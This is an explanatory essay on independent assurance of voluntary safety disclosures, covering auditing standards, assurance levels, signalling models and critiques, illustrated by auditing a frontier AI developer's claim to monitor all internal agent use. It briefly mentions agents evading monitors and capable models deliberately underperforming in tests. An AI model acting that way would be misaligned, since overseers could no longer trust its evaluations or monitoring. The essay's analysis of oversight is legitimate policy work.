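# Independent assurance of voluntary corporate safety disclosures and its effects on trust and cost

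## What it means to have a safety disclosure independently checked

Independent assurance is a check by an outside party, the auditor, of something a company has published about itself. The auditor compares the company's statement with stated criteria and writes a conclusion for readers outside the company. The practice is most familiar from financial accounts, where the law usually requires it. For more than two decades, companies have also bought assurance, often by choice, for reports on their environmental and social record. Some developers of advanced AI now let outsiders review what they publish about safety. The auditor can be an accounting firm, an engineering firm or a specialist non-profit. Usually the company chooses and pays its auditor, which is known as the auditee-pays model.

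A voluntary disclosure is a statement that a company publishes about its own conduct or risks without a legal duty to do so. For example, a cement maker might announce that it emitted four million tonnes of carbon dioxide last year, even though no law requires it to report its emissions. Readers cannot inspect the kilns or the fuel invoices, so without an auditor they must rely on the company's word and what they know of its reputation.

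Frontier AI developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have voluntarily adopted three kinds of safety document. A safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several of these developers belong, describes how a developer usually tests whether a model crosses a threshold, such as substantial help with making a biological weapon, and if it does, applies safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A system card gives the results of the developer's tests on a particular model. In a risk report, the developer argues how large the risks from its models are and why. An auditor would have to check whether the developer kept the promises in its framework and whether the results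 in the system card are accurate. The auditor would also have to judge whether the evidence supports the argument in the risk report, which is a very different task from adding up tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### The parts of an assurance engagement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the international standards for assurance engagements. Its *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists five elements that every engagement must have: a three-party relationship, an appropriate subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient appropriate evidence and a written report. For the cement maker, the three parties are the auditor, the company and the intended users, perhaps investors and large customers. The subject matter is the gas the plants emitted. The criteria are the rules for measuring it, which specify the plants and gases to count and the conversion factors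 for each fuel. The evidence is meter readings and fuel invoices. In an attestation engagement, the usual arrangement, the company measures the emissions and the auditor checks the result.

If any of these elements is missing, the work is not assurance. For example, a consultant who helps a company prepare its records for a future audit may help it a great deal, but does not report to anyone outside the company or reach a conclusion that outsiders could use.

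Criteria cause the most trouble outside finance. The general rules are in ISAE 3000, an international standard reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended users. A company may write its own, but an auditor who finds them unsuitable should normally refuse the engagement. In the standard's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months, so the two could reach opposite results about the same customers. Emissions accounting has widely used rules, but most AI safety claims still need rules to be written.

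### The international standards

Since December 2015, ISAE 3000 (Revised) has governed assurance reports on almost anything other than historical financial information. It covered sustainability reports, with a companion standard, ISAE 3410, for greenhouse gas statements (Venter and Krasodomska, 2024, *Research on extended external reporting assurance*). In November 2024 the IAASB issued a dedicated replacement for sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000. Auditors may apply it early, but it takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. From then on, ISAE 3000 no longer applies internationally to sustainability information, according to the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance* (2025). Auditors in a country that has not yet adopted ISSA 5000 can keep using ISAE 3000, but cannot claim that the engagement complies with IAASB standards.

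IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*, updated in September 2026, lists 24 jurisdictions that have adopted ISSA 5000 or a local equivalent, including Australia, Brazil and the United Kingdom. In China and Japan, adoption so far covers only voluntary engagements. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants is still aligning its own standards with ISSA 5000, and the European Commission is developing rules for mandatory limited assurance based on it.

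Non-accountants may use both ISSA 5000 and ISAE 3000 if they meet ethical and quality-control rules at least as demanding as those for accountants. ISSA 5000 covers environmental, social, governance and other sustainability-related matters, and the IAASB directs auditors to ISAE 3000 for other subjects. A claim about the control of AI systems would probably fall under ISAE 3000, which gives the auditor a procedure but doesn't define adequate control.

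### Limited and reasonable assurance

Suppose an AI developer publishes the claim "our monitoring covers all internal use of our AI agents". Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developer's staff use them to write code and run experiments, and a separate system monitors the agents for dangerous behaviour.

Before checking starts, someone has to define the claim's terms precisely. "Internal use" might or might not include agents that contractors run, or agents that other agents start. "Covers" might mean that a log exists, or that something reads the log. Suppose the developer defines the claim to mean that every agent session on company machines between January and June produced a complete log, and that the monitoring system scanned that log within an hour. The same criteria serve for both levels of assurance, because criteria too vague for the deeper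 check are also too vague for the lighter one.

Limited assurance is the lighter check. The auditor interviews the engineers who run the monitoring, considers how the company prepared the claim, and compares the quarterly totals of agent sessions and logs. The auditor may also examine a small selection of sessions more closely. If the totals agree and the answers are consistent, the work can end there. If one quarter has noticeably fewer logs than sessions, the auditor must investigate further until it is clear either that the gap probably does not make the claim materially wrong or that it does. If the auditor finds no problems, the report would end with wording such as "On the basis of our work, nothing came to our attention to make us believe that the monitoring claim is materially wrong under the stated criteria."

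Reasonable assurance is the deeper check and requires more than asking the staff. The auditor examines how the company's controls work, confirms by inspection or observation that they exist, and, where the conclusion relies on them, tests whether they operated throughout the six months. For this claim, the auditor would want a list of agents from records that the monitoring team does not keep, such as cloud bills and access keys, and would trace a sample of sessions from that list to their logs. The separate list matters because the claim contains the word "all", and a sample from the monitoring system's own records cannot include an agent that the system missed. The auditor might also start an unannounced agent and see whether it appears. A clean report would give a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the monitoring claim is correct in all material respects under the stated criteria."

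Auditors do not always give a clean conclusion. If agents on one research cluster ran without logs, the auditor could give a qualified conclusion that the disclosure is correct "except for" that cluster, or an adverse conclusion if the gap was large and widespread. If the developer withheld the cluster's records, the auditor might decline to give a conclusion.

Reasonable assurance still falls short of certainty, since auditors work from samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance is harder to interpret because it covers a wide range. Under ISAE 3000, it can be anything from a level that raises readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports with the same closing sentence can therefore rest on very different amounts of work. Auditors must summarise their procedures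 for this reason, although Venter and Krasodomska expect the wording of assurance statements to follow the standards so closely that it reveals little about quality beyond scope and level. AI researchers have proposed a separate scale for AI, the AI Assurance Levels.

Even the positive opinion is only about coverage. It would still be correct if the monitoring system scanned every log and missed every dangerous act in them. A reader who takes the opinion to mean that the agents are safe is an example of what accountants call the expectation gap, the difference between what readers think an assurance report guarantees and what the auditor did.

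### What assurance is not

Model testing examines the AI model itself rather than a statement about it. Outside testers use methods they choose to try to make the model do something dangerous, then describe what happened. They might show that an agent can evade the monitor, which an audit of coverage would not reveal, but they could not establish whether the monitor was switched on everywhere. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes this work from confirmation, in which an outsider examines the developer's own assessment by rerunning tests, reviewing their design or checking the argument that leads from the results to the safety claim. Confirmation comes close to assurance, but becomes assurance only when the outsider works to stated criteria and writes a conclusion for readers beyond the developer. The Forum notes a lack of technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities.

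In management-system certification, a certifier compares a company's policies, responsibilities and review procedures with a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI. A certified developer has a procedure for deciding what to monitor, but its statement that it monitors all agents may still be false.

Raters who use only public information need no access to the company. They can read ten safety frameworks and identify which ones lack a commitment to monitor internal use. But they cannot tell whether a developer that made this commitment kept it, unless a leak or an accident reveals it.

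### How many companies have their reports assured

Most of the world's largest companies now have their sustainability information assured. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (2026), from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), covers about 1,400 large companies in 22 jurisdictions, three-quarters of which obtained some assurance for 2024. Morrison's summary of the same survey, *ESG Assurance Practices Continue to Evolve* (2026), gives the 2019 share as 51% and reports that 83% of the 2024 engagements gave limited assurance. In the United States, 88% of the companies surveyed had some assurance, nearly all of it limited.

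Smaller companies buy assurance much less often than larger ones. Of the 12,900 listed companies that disclosed sustainability information in 2024, 42% obtained assurance, according to an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) figure in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Corporate Sustainability* (2025). The OECD's *Global Corporate Sustainability Report 2025* (2025) puts assurance coverage at 81% of world market capitalisation, up from 66% two years earlier.

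Audit firms carried out 59% of the engagements in the IFAC survey, and other providers did the rest. In the United States, audit firms carried out only 32%. The OECD observes that many European companies hire the same firm for their financial audit and their sustainability assurance, and it advises regulators there to watch for conflicts of interest.

These rates overstate how much checking takes place. In an earlier edition of the survey, IFAC (2023) explained that a company counted as assured even if the auditor had checked only a single emissions number. IFAC's *State of Play* (2024), which extended the research to countries outside the G20, found that 97% of companies with assurance had their emissions figures checked, but only 51% had assurance across all four categories of information tracked. Some of this assurance is also no longer voluntary. Morrison reports that much of the latest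 year's growth came from new legal requirements in Turkey and India.

### Three things called trust

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor's conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of its intended users. Confidence can mean belief in the report, which is the view that this particular statement is true. It can also mean trust in the company, which is a broader willingness to buy from it, invest in it or leave it unregulated. Warranted trust means believing a statement more when it is true and less when it is false.

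Assurance can make readers trust a disclosure more without giving them good reason to. After a clean limited-assurance conclusion, readers may believe the claim about monitoring coverage more than they did. A legislator may go further and decide that the developer is careful in general, although the auditor examined only one sentence. The added trust is warranted only if the auditor would have reached a different conclusion had a research cluster gone unmonitored. An experiment showing that people believe assured statements more than unassured ones therefore doesn't show whether their trust is warranted. To test that, researchers need to include false statements as well as true ones. Assurance also succeeds when a qualified conclusion makes readers doubt a false claim, though the company that paid for it may disagree.

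### Four kinds of cost

The auditor's fee is the most visible cost but may not be the largest. Staff also have to spend time writing down criteria, keeping records that an outsider can follow, and answering the auditor's questions. A developer that never kept an inventory of its agents would have to build one before anyone could check a claim about all of them. Some of this spending would be worthwhile even without an auditor, so it is hard to say how much of it to count as a cost of assurance.

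The third drawback is delay. According to Morrison, large US companies released assured sustainability information an average of 124 days after their financial audit reports in 2024, up from 108 days the year before. Auditors don't cause all of that gap, because emissions data are slow to collect and many US companies publish sustainability reports separately from their accounts. But a four-month lag would matter more to an AI developer, which may have replaced the model covered by the disclosure by then.

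Finally, an independent check can expose secrets and create legal liability. An auditor of the monitoring claim would see logs, code and security arrangements that competitors and attackers would also like to see. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a developer's tests in full if this would reveal sensitive capabilities or intellectual property, or require infrastructure that the developer cannot safely share. A written finding that the monitoring missed a cluster could also reach a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer, and an auditor who signed a clean opinion on a false claim might be sued. The company and the auditor therefore both have a reason to keep the claim narrow and the conclusion cautious.

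## The case that assurance earns trust and repays its cost

For most of the past two decades, few laws required companies to buy assurance for their sustainability reports. Many bought it anyway, despite the fees, the delay and the risk of exposure. Economists' explanation for why this spending makes sense starts from the fact that companies know more about their own operations than the readers of their reports do.

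An AI developer that claims to monitor all internal use of its agents knows, or can find out, whether the claim is true, but its customers can't. They know that some companies exaggerate, so they only partly believe any such claim. A developer that spent heavily on monitoring is then believed no more than one that made the claim and did no monitoring, and it loses money by being careful. It would pay to prove its claim. If an outsider whom customers trust checks the claim, and a careless developer could not pass the check, the careful one recovers the credibility it had lost. Economists call this signalling, in which buyers learn about a company from a costly step that only companies with true claims would take.

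This argument works only if every step in it is true. Customers would pay nothing extra for a check if they already fully believed the claim or didn't care whether it was true. A developer that does not know how dangerous its own model is has no private knowledge to prove.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 companies make the same claim about their products and 60 of them are telling the truth. The product is worth 10 to a buyer if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Buyers know that 60% of the claims are true but cannot tell which ones, so they pay 6 for any company's product.

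Now an auditor offers a perfect check for a fee of 2. An honest company that buys the check sells at 10 and keeps 8, which is more than the 6 it would keep without it. A dishonest company would be paying 2 to expose itself, so it doesn't buy the check. Buyers soon work out that companies without a check are dishonest, and they pay nothing for unchecked claims.

The check leaves honest companies better off and lets buyers believe what they read, but it lowers the total value. The 60 true claims are worth 10 each, or 600 in total, with or without the check, but 120 now goes on fees, which leaves 480. Honest companies gain 120 between them and dishonest ones lose 240, and this transfer may be fair. Buyers break even in both cases because they pay exactly what they expect to get.

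Assurance repays its cost to society only if better information changes what someone does. Suppose a dishonest company could make its claim true by spending 3. Without a check, it has no reason to do so because it gets 6 either way. With a check, it can spend 3 on better conduct and 2 on the fee, sell at 10 and keep 5 instead of nothing. If all 40 dishonest companies do this, the total rises to 680.

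| Situation | Each of the 60 honest companies keeps | Each of the other 40 keeps | Total after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 6 | 6 | 600 |
| Check for 2, nobody changes behaviour | 8 | 0 | 480 |
| Check for 2, and the other 40 spend 3 each to make their claims true | 8 | 5 | 680 |

Buyers might change their behaviour too. The example treats a false claim as worthless, but someone who relies on a false safety claim can get hurt, so it is probably more realistic to count false safety claims as harmful. If each one leaves a buyer 5 worse off, the 40 false claims take away 200, and the total without a check is only 400. A check that steers buyers away from those companies raises the total to 480, even if no company improves.

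The result also depends on how many false claims the check catches. Suppose it catches only half and every company applies. Then 80 companies pass, of which 60 are honest, and buyers pay 7.5 for a checked claim. A dishonest company has an even chance of collecting 7.5 for a fee of 2, so it keeps applying. An honest company keeps 5.5 after the fee, less than it had before anyone offered a check, and it can't drop out because buyers would take that as a bad sign. At a fee of 2 and a price of 10, the auditor has to catch more than 80% of false claims to keep dishonest companies away.

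### When companies choose how well to behave

*Voluntary Assurance of Voluntary CSR Disclosure* (Bagnoli and Watts, 2017) formally models this argument for corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports. Companies in the model differ in how much they can gain from responsible conduct. Each chooses how responsibly to act, whether to publish a report, and what quality of assurance to buy, if any. Readers see the report but not the conduct. Activists and other outsiders may expose an exaggeration, and assurance makes exposure more likely.

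In a stable outcome, readers either can tell more responsible companies from less responsible ones by their reports (a separating equilibrium) or cannot (a pooling equilibrium). Bagnoli and Watts show that separation requires a high enough chance that someone will catch a company misdescribing itself. Where activists watch closely, their scrutiny can be enough, and no company needs an auditor. Where they don't, the more responsible company buys assurance if it is not too expensive, choosing a quality just good enough to set itself apart. Because readers can then infer conduct from reports, all companies do more responsible activity. A check has to change behaviour in this way to create value rather than only redistribute it.

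The reports in this outcome are not strictly accurate, because the same conditions that let readers work out how a company behaves also lead the most responsible companies to exaggerate. Readers still judge correctly from the claims which companies do more, so their trust is partly warranted, but they would be wrong to take the figures literally.

Bagnoli and Watts also find that when companies rely on assurance to distinguish themselves from others, closer monitoring by activists leads them to choose better assurance. Activists and auditors therefore complement each other. A company that used its audit to persuade outsiders to stop monitoring it would weaken the pressure on it to choose a good one.

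The model fits actual practice best when assurance is uncommon. Bagnoli and Watts cite a count in which only 230 of 2,649 CSR reports published between 1993 and 2010 had independent assurance. By 2024 most large US companies had at least limited assurance, so buying it does little to set a company apart. A company could still stand out by paying for a deeper check, but only if readers noticed the difference, and the standard wording of assurance reports makes that hard.

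### Why an auditor might reveal little

The discussion so far has assumed that the auditor reports whatever it finds. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) modeled a profit-seeking certifier that decides how much to publish. In the model, sellers know their own quality and cannot change it. The certifier can discover that quality, and it sets its fee and disclosure rule in advance. Lizzeri found that, in a class of such markets, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains.

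A monopoly auditor can earn more by publishing only "pass" than by publishing exact grades. Suppose that, of the 60 honest companies in the earlier example, 20 have excellent monitoring worth 20 to a buyer and 40 have barely adequate monitoring worth 5, so the average is still 10. If the auditor publishes exact grades and charges everyone the same fee, it can charge 5 and serve all 60, earning 300, or charge 20 and serve only the best 20, earning 400. If it publishes only "pass", buyers pay the average of 10 to any company that passed, so the auditor can charge all 60 almost 10 each and earn nearly 600. The companies pay the fee because buyers pay nothing for an unchecked claim, but they keep almost none of the benefit. The excellent companies get no reward for being better than adequate.

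A rival auditor could undo this by offering the best 20 an exact grade at a lower price. Lizzeri shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, so the number of qualified auditors matters for what readers learn as well as for the fee.

The result changes with the assumptions, though a profit-seeking certifier still tends to withhold some information. In *Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries*, sellers choose how much quality to produce, and a monopoly certifier gives buyers noisy signals of it. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, consider a good whose quality is initially unknown. The certifier's preferred design informs only some sellers about their quality. Buyers therefore get only partial disclosure, since they cannot tell whether a silent seller had a bad result or learned nothing. This setup may suit AI developers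 better than Lizzeri's, because they often have to test a model to find out what it can do.

Real certifiers often publish less than they know. According to *Coarse Grades*, Underwriters Laboratory, which tests consumer products, typically keeps exact results confidential and gives companies a pass/fail label. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the expected energy use and cost. A pass/fail label also attracts middling companies that would never pay for an exact grade, and readers then learn something about them, so a coarse label doesn't prove that the certifier is a greedy monopolist.

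Lizzeri's monopolist has more freedom than most auditors, who have to follow assurance standards on what to report. But a clean conclusion is still much like a pass grade, because readers can't tell from it whether the company passed easily or barely.

### The case from accountants and AI researchers

Accountants tend to describe the benefit as confidence rather than a way of sorting companies. The worked example assumed that buyers would believe the check. Accountants think readers have reason to believe it because the auditor is independent and bound by professional rules.

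*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for extending this kind of checking to AI developers. It proposes that independent experts with deep access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. Two of its many authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance tied to certification and would gain from wider auditing. The paper notes that not all its authors endorse every claim.

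They start from the view that publishing more cannot solve the trust problem by itself. Some details should stay secret, because explaining exactly how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon would help that person, and fully describing the model's safeguards would help people break them. Much of the rest means little to readers without technical training. Readers also have good reason to doubt companies that are "checking their own homework". An auditor can see the secret material, interpret it and publish a conclusion.

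Brundage and colleagues expect the gap between public and private information to grow. Developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders cannot test them. More capable models may also deliberately perform badly in tests, so their outputs alone would reveal less about what they can do.

The paper contains the signalling argument too. Responsible developers spend more on safety, while less cautious ones can make similar claims for less money. Audits would make the difference visible and let developers compete on it. But several of the benefits that Brundage and colleagues describe would exist even if buyers never paid a higher price:

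- Outsiders find problems that insiders miss. The UK and US government AI institutes found safety issues in tests before release, and developers fixed them.
- One audit can serve many customers. A hospital and a bank that buy the same model would not each have to hire experts to examine it.
- An auditor who works with several developers can spread good practice among them.
- A company that relied on an audited model has a record of reasonable care if someone later sues it.

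The case for the first benefit is the strongest because government testers have already delivered it, although they examined models and did not give assurance on published statements. The other benefits are mostly predictions drawn from industries with longer experience of auditing. Brundage and colleagues say that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist when they wrote.

They also acknowledge that every audit costs something and that deeper audits cost more. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how far an auditor relies on what the company provides. They recommend AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At AAL-4 the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

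Their argument is in some tension with the signalling story. In the worked example, an honest company gains by getting a check that others avoid. Brundage and colleagues worry that if only some developers submit to audits, the responsible ones will bear a cost that their rivals avoid. Either can happen, so the private case for voluntary auditing depends heavily on whether buyers reward an audited developer by more than the audit costs. In sustainability reporting, researchers have looked for such a reward in the form of cheaper capital. For AI, Brundage and colleagues look to insurers, large customers and governments to provide it.

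### Demand from insurers

Like the buyer in the worked example, an insurer cannot see which companies use AI carefully. If it charges them all an average premium, careful companies find the price too high while careless ones are happy to pay. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to give insurers the information they need to offer better terms to audited developers and to businesses that use audited models. Speaking to Fortune (2025), AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags and anti-lock brakes.

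So far, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed this year to exclude AI from policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of exclusion requests. CSIS, a Washington think tank, received funding for this research from Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed AI verifiers. Even so, in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers that CSIS cites, more than 90% said they needed AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, though they may not do so in practice.

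Insurers in a small specialist market do ask for checks. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover to companies that are certified against its own standard, AIUC-1, with third-party evaluations every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 risk categories to qualify. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that Armilla, another specialist, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems in deciding what to cover.

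This is real demand for independent checking, and it has an advantage over having the audited company pay its auditor, because an insurer that certifies careless companies has to pay their claims. That incentive is weaker at AIUC because a larger insurer, Beazley, backs the policies. The checks also concern how an AI product behaves in a customer's business, so the public cannot use them to judge whether a frontier developer's risk report is accurate.

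Insurers are less likely to demand that kind of audit. CSIS cites press reports that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both explored setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies. Insuring through a captive would not bring in an independent party with a reason to insist on an audit. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

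A bigger insurance market would not necessarily produce more checking. CSIS discusses research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic that a dedicated AI insurance market will develop, and note that existing policies already pay some AI claims. If they are right, companies may be able to get cover without an audit. In October 2026, Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* still described insurers as weighing how far to cover AI risks.

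### Demand from customers and governments

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win contracts with large companies and governments that hesitate to adopt AI. ElevenLabs similarly presents its certification as an answer to the fears about data leaks and unauthorised actions that keep businesses from using AI agents. This shows that ElevenLabs thinks its customers want such reassurance, but not how much more they will pay for it.

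Customers of frontier developers have a motive to ask for audits. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. If a model causes a larger loss, the customer bears most of it. But customers may not have the bargaining power to insist on an audit. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, even large companies report accepting terms they would refuse from other suppliers. A company that believes it must have a frontier model cannot walk away from an unchecked claim as easily as the buyers in the worked example could.

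Governments have more leverage as buyers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits, at a stated assurance level and by accredited auditors, before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 creates a legal incentive instead. The state may license up to five private verifiers in a pilot from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part, and verification of an AI deployment will count as evidence in their favour if someone sues, according to CSIS. They would have this benefit even if customers paid nothing extra.

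None of these buyers can influence every developer. Some developers do not sell to governments, and Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as one that does not prioritise selling to businesses, or even releasing its systems. The people a dangerous model would harm may also have no contract with the developer, so its prices do not reflect what an accurate safety claim is worth to them. Brundage and colleagues therefore see legally required audits as a hedge against weak market demand, although they warn that a mandate could burden developers without making AI correspondingly safer.

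## The case that assurance mainly adds cost and the appearance of safety

Nearly all of these expected benefits require that readers use the auditor's conclusion and that the conclusion be worth using. Sceptics deny one or the other. The business version of their case is that readers ignore the check, so the company wastes its money, while the critical version is that readers rely on the check and it misleads them. People often make both complaints at once, but a reader who ignores an assurance report can't be misled by it. Both complaints could be true only of different audiences, for example if investors ignored a report that falsely reassured legislators.

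The complaints also call for different remedies. If readers ignore assurance, companies can stop buying it and only the auditors will lose out. If assurance misleads readers, abolishing it would help, but making it stricter might help more.

### When readers ignore the check

Suppose all 100 companies in the worked example pay 2 for a check and buyers ignore it. Every claim still sells for 6, so each company keeps 4, and together they spend 200 on fees. This could easily happen with sustainability reports, because the assured figures often appear months after the accounts, the assurers' conclusions all sound alike, and so many large companies have their reports assured that it hardly sets any of them apart.

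But the business version doesn't easily explain why companies keep paying, since any company in the example could drop the check and keep 6 instead of 4. One possible reason is that companies hire auditors because their rivals have them. *Assessing and improving the quality of sustainability reports* (Boiral, Heras-Saizarbitoria and Brotherton, 2017) describes a theory that companies under strong outside pressure adopt new practices superficially to look legitimate, and grow more alike as they do so. This explanation only works, though, if somebody notices that a company has an auditor, even if nobody reads the report, so it is already close to the critical version.

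### When readers believe too much

The best-known critique of auditing is *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), by Michael Power of the London School of Economics. It describes how auditing spread from finance to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment, beginning in the early 1980s, and traces its rise to political demands for accountability. An organisation that expects an audit produces things an auditor can check, such as written procedures, sign-offs and records. The auditor then often examines those instead of the work itself, so an organisation can pass an audit even when the work is done badly.

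Management can weaken the assurance of a voluntary safety disclosure before the audit begins, because it decides what to have checked. Critics whom Boiral and colleagues review call this managerial capture, in which managers control what goes into the report and auditors depend on what managers give them. A developer could ask for assurance on the monitoring of its best-run computing cluster and leave out the others.

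The auditor may then check procedures rather than outcomes. AA1000, a sustainability assurance standard from the British non-profit AccountAbility, allows auditors to assess how a company manages and communicates its performance "without verifying the reliability of the reported information". For the monitoring claim, an auditor working this way could confirm that the developer has a policy, a responsible team and a log without learning whether the monitor detects dangerous acts.

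Finally, the company publishes the conclusion. A reader who sees only the words "independently assured" doesn't know that management chose the cluster or that the auditor mostly looked at paperwork.

Researchers have found signs of each problem in published assurance statements. O'Dwyer and Owen (2005), in *Assurance statement practice in environmental, social and sustainability reporting*, studied statements in reports shortlisted for a 2002 British and European reporting award, which were presumably better than average. They judged the statements against three sets of assurance guidelines and questioned the auditors' independence. Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020), in *Sustainability reporting assurance*, read 337 assured reports from mining and energy companies and concluded that the assurance statements did not demonstrate a substantial or credible verification process. They found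 that the statements relied on procedural accounting language and mostly left out critical sustainability issues.

Both studies examined what auditors wrote, which is weaker evidence about what they did. An auditor who found ten errors and had the company correct them before publication could issue the same bland statement as one who barely looked. The studies do show that readers can't tell these auditors apart, which is a serious problem when readers have only the statement.

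*Ethical Issues in the Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (2019), by Boiral and co-authors, draws on interviews with 38 people who provide assurance. Most of the ethical problems they described fell into four connected groups: commercial pressure, largely symbolic verification, overlap between auditing and consulting, and familiarity with the companies they audit. For example, a firm that advises a company on its report and then assures it is partly checking its own advice. These accounts carry some weight because auditors have little obvious reason to criticize their own profession, but they do not show how often an auditor approved a false statement.

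Power has since become more cautious about how far his argument goes. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he accepts critics' points that the book concentrated on the UK, tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and had no theory of the mechanism that sustains the effects of auditing. Sampling on the dependent variable means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. Someone who studies only hollow audits will learn how audits become hollow, but not how common that is. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), which models how audit trails spread through organisations, Power concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine what organisations value and may even add to it.

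People who work on AI evaluation have similar worries. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, by Apollo Research, which itself tests AI models, lists false confidence, "safety washing" and overfitting among the possible limits of audits. Overfitting here would mean that a developer tunes its system to pass the particular audit. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the AI policy researcher Miranda Bogen warns that vague ideas of what an audit is could lead to laws and standards that look effective but achieve little. These are predictions, since frontier AI auditing has hardly begun. However, a commenter on the forum post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators' work often helped to get AI regulation passed, so testing does not necessarily take the place of law.

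### What a weak auditor costs honest companies

Assurance can do damage even when nobody is misled. When the auditor in the worked example caught only half of the false claims, 80 companies passed, buyers paid 7.5 for a pass, and honest companies kept 5.5 after the fee instead of 6.

All 100 companies would be better off if the auditor closed, but each has a good reason to keep paying it, because buyers pay nothing for an unchecked claim once everyone else applies for the check. Buyers are right to refuse, since at any price between 1.75 and 5.5 only dishonest companies would skip the check. A dishonest company has an even chance of selling at 7.5 and pays the auditor 2 either way, so it expects to keep 1.75 and would skip the check for anything more. An honest company would need more than 5.5.

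In the critical version, buyers overrate the auditor. If they treat a pass as proof, they pay 10 for each of the 80 passed products, or 800 in total, and get goods worth only 600.

| How buyers treat the check | Price of a passed claim | Each honest company keeps | Each dishonest company keeps, on average | Buyers gain or lose | Total after fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check exists | – | 6 | 6 | 0 | 600 |
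| They ignore it | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 400 |
| They know it misses half of false claims | 7.5 | 5.5 | 1.75 | 0 | 400 |
| They take a pass as proof | 10 | 8 | 3 | −200 | 400 |

The 200 in fees is wasted in every case with a check, because the check changes nobody's conduct. Companies bear this loss when buyers ignore the check or judge it correctly, but buyers bear it when they trust the check too much. Honest companies then do better than they would with no check, so they have little reason to complain that the auditor is lenient. This may help explain how weak assurance survives.

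An imperfect auditor can still be worth having. If every company applies and buyers judge the auditor correctly, one that catches five-eighths of false claims leaves honest companies with 6, as before, and a better one leaves them with more. The total also changes if false safety claims hurt people. If each false claim leaves a buyer 5 worse off, an auditor that catches 20 of them prevents 100 in harm, which would justify a fee below 1 per company but not 200 in total fees.

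### Auditors who compete for clients

Auditors may be weak because their clients prefer them that way. Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, makes this argument about AI in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), which criticises a proposal from Fathom, the non-profit that promotes licensed AI verifiers. Under the proposal, the government sets standards for safety outcomes and licenses private organisations to certify developers against them. Developers can choose whether to take part, and those that do get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that fails to deliver the outcomes can lose its licence.

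Scholl expects developers to choose whichever verifier is quickest and cheapest. Verifiers would then apply the minimum rules the government allows and compete on speed and price, because being stricter would lose them business.

This is nearly the opposite of Lizzeri's result, in which competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Which result holds depends on whether buyers can tell a strict auditor from a lenient one. Suppose the strict auditor is perfect and charges 2, while the lenient one charges 1. If buyers can tell their passes apart, honest companies pay for the strict auditor because its pass lets them sell at 10. That leaves the lenient auditor with dishonest clients, so its passes become worthless. If buyers can't tell the passes apart, honest companies save 1 by hiring the lenient auditor, dishonest ones join them, and the strict auditor has no clients. Standard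 wording in assurance reports makes the second outcome more likely.

Scholl cites the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent. By his account, banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If someone at the agency thought a package did not deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank took its business to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the rating a bank wanted would have lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival.

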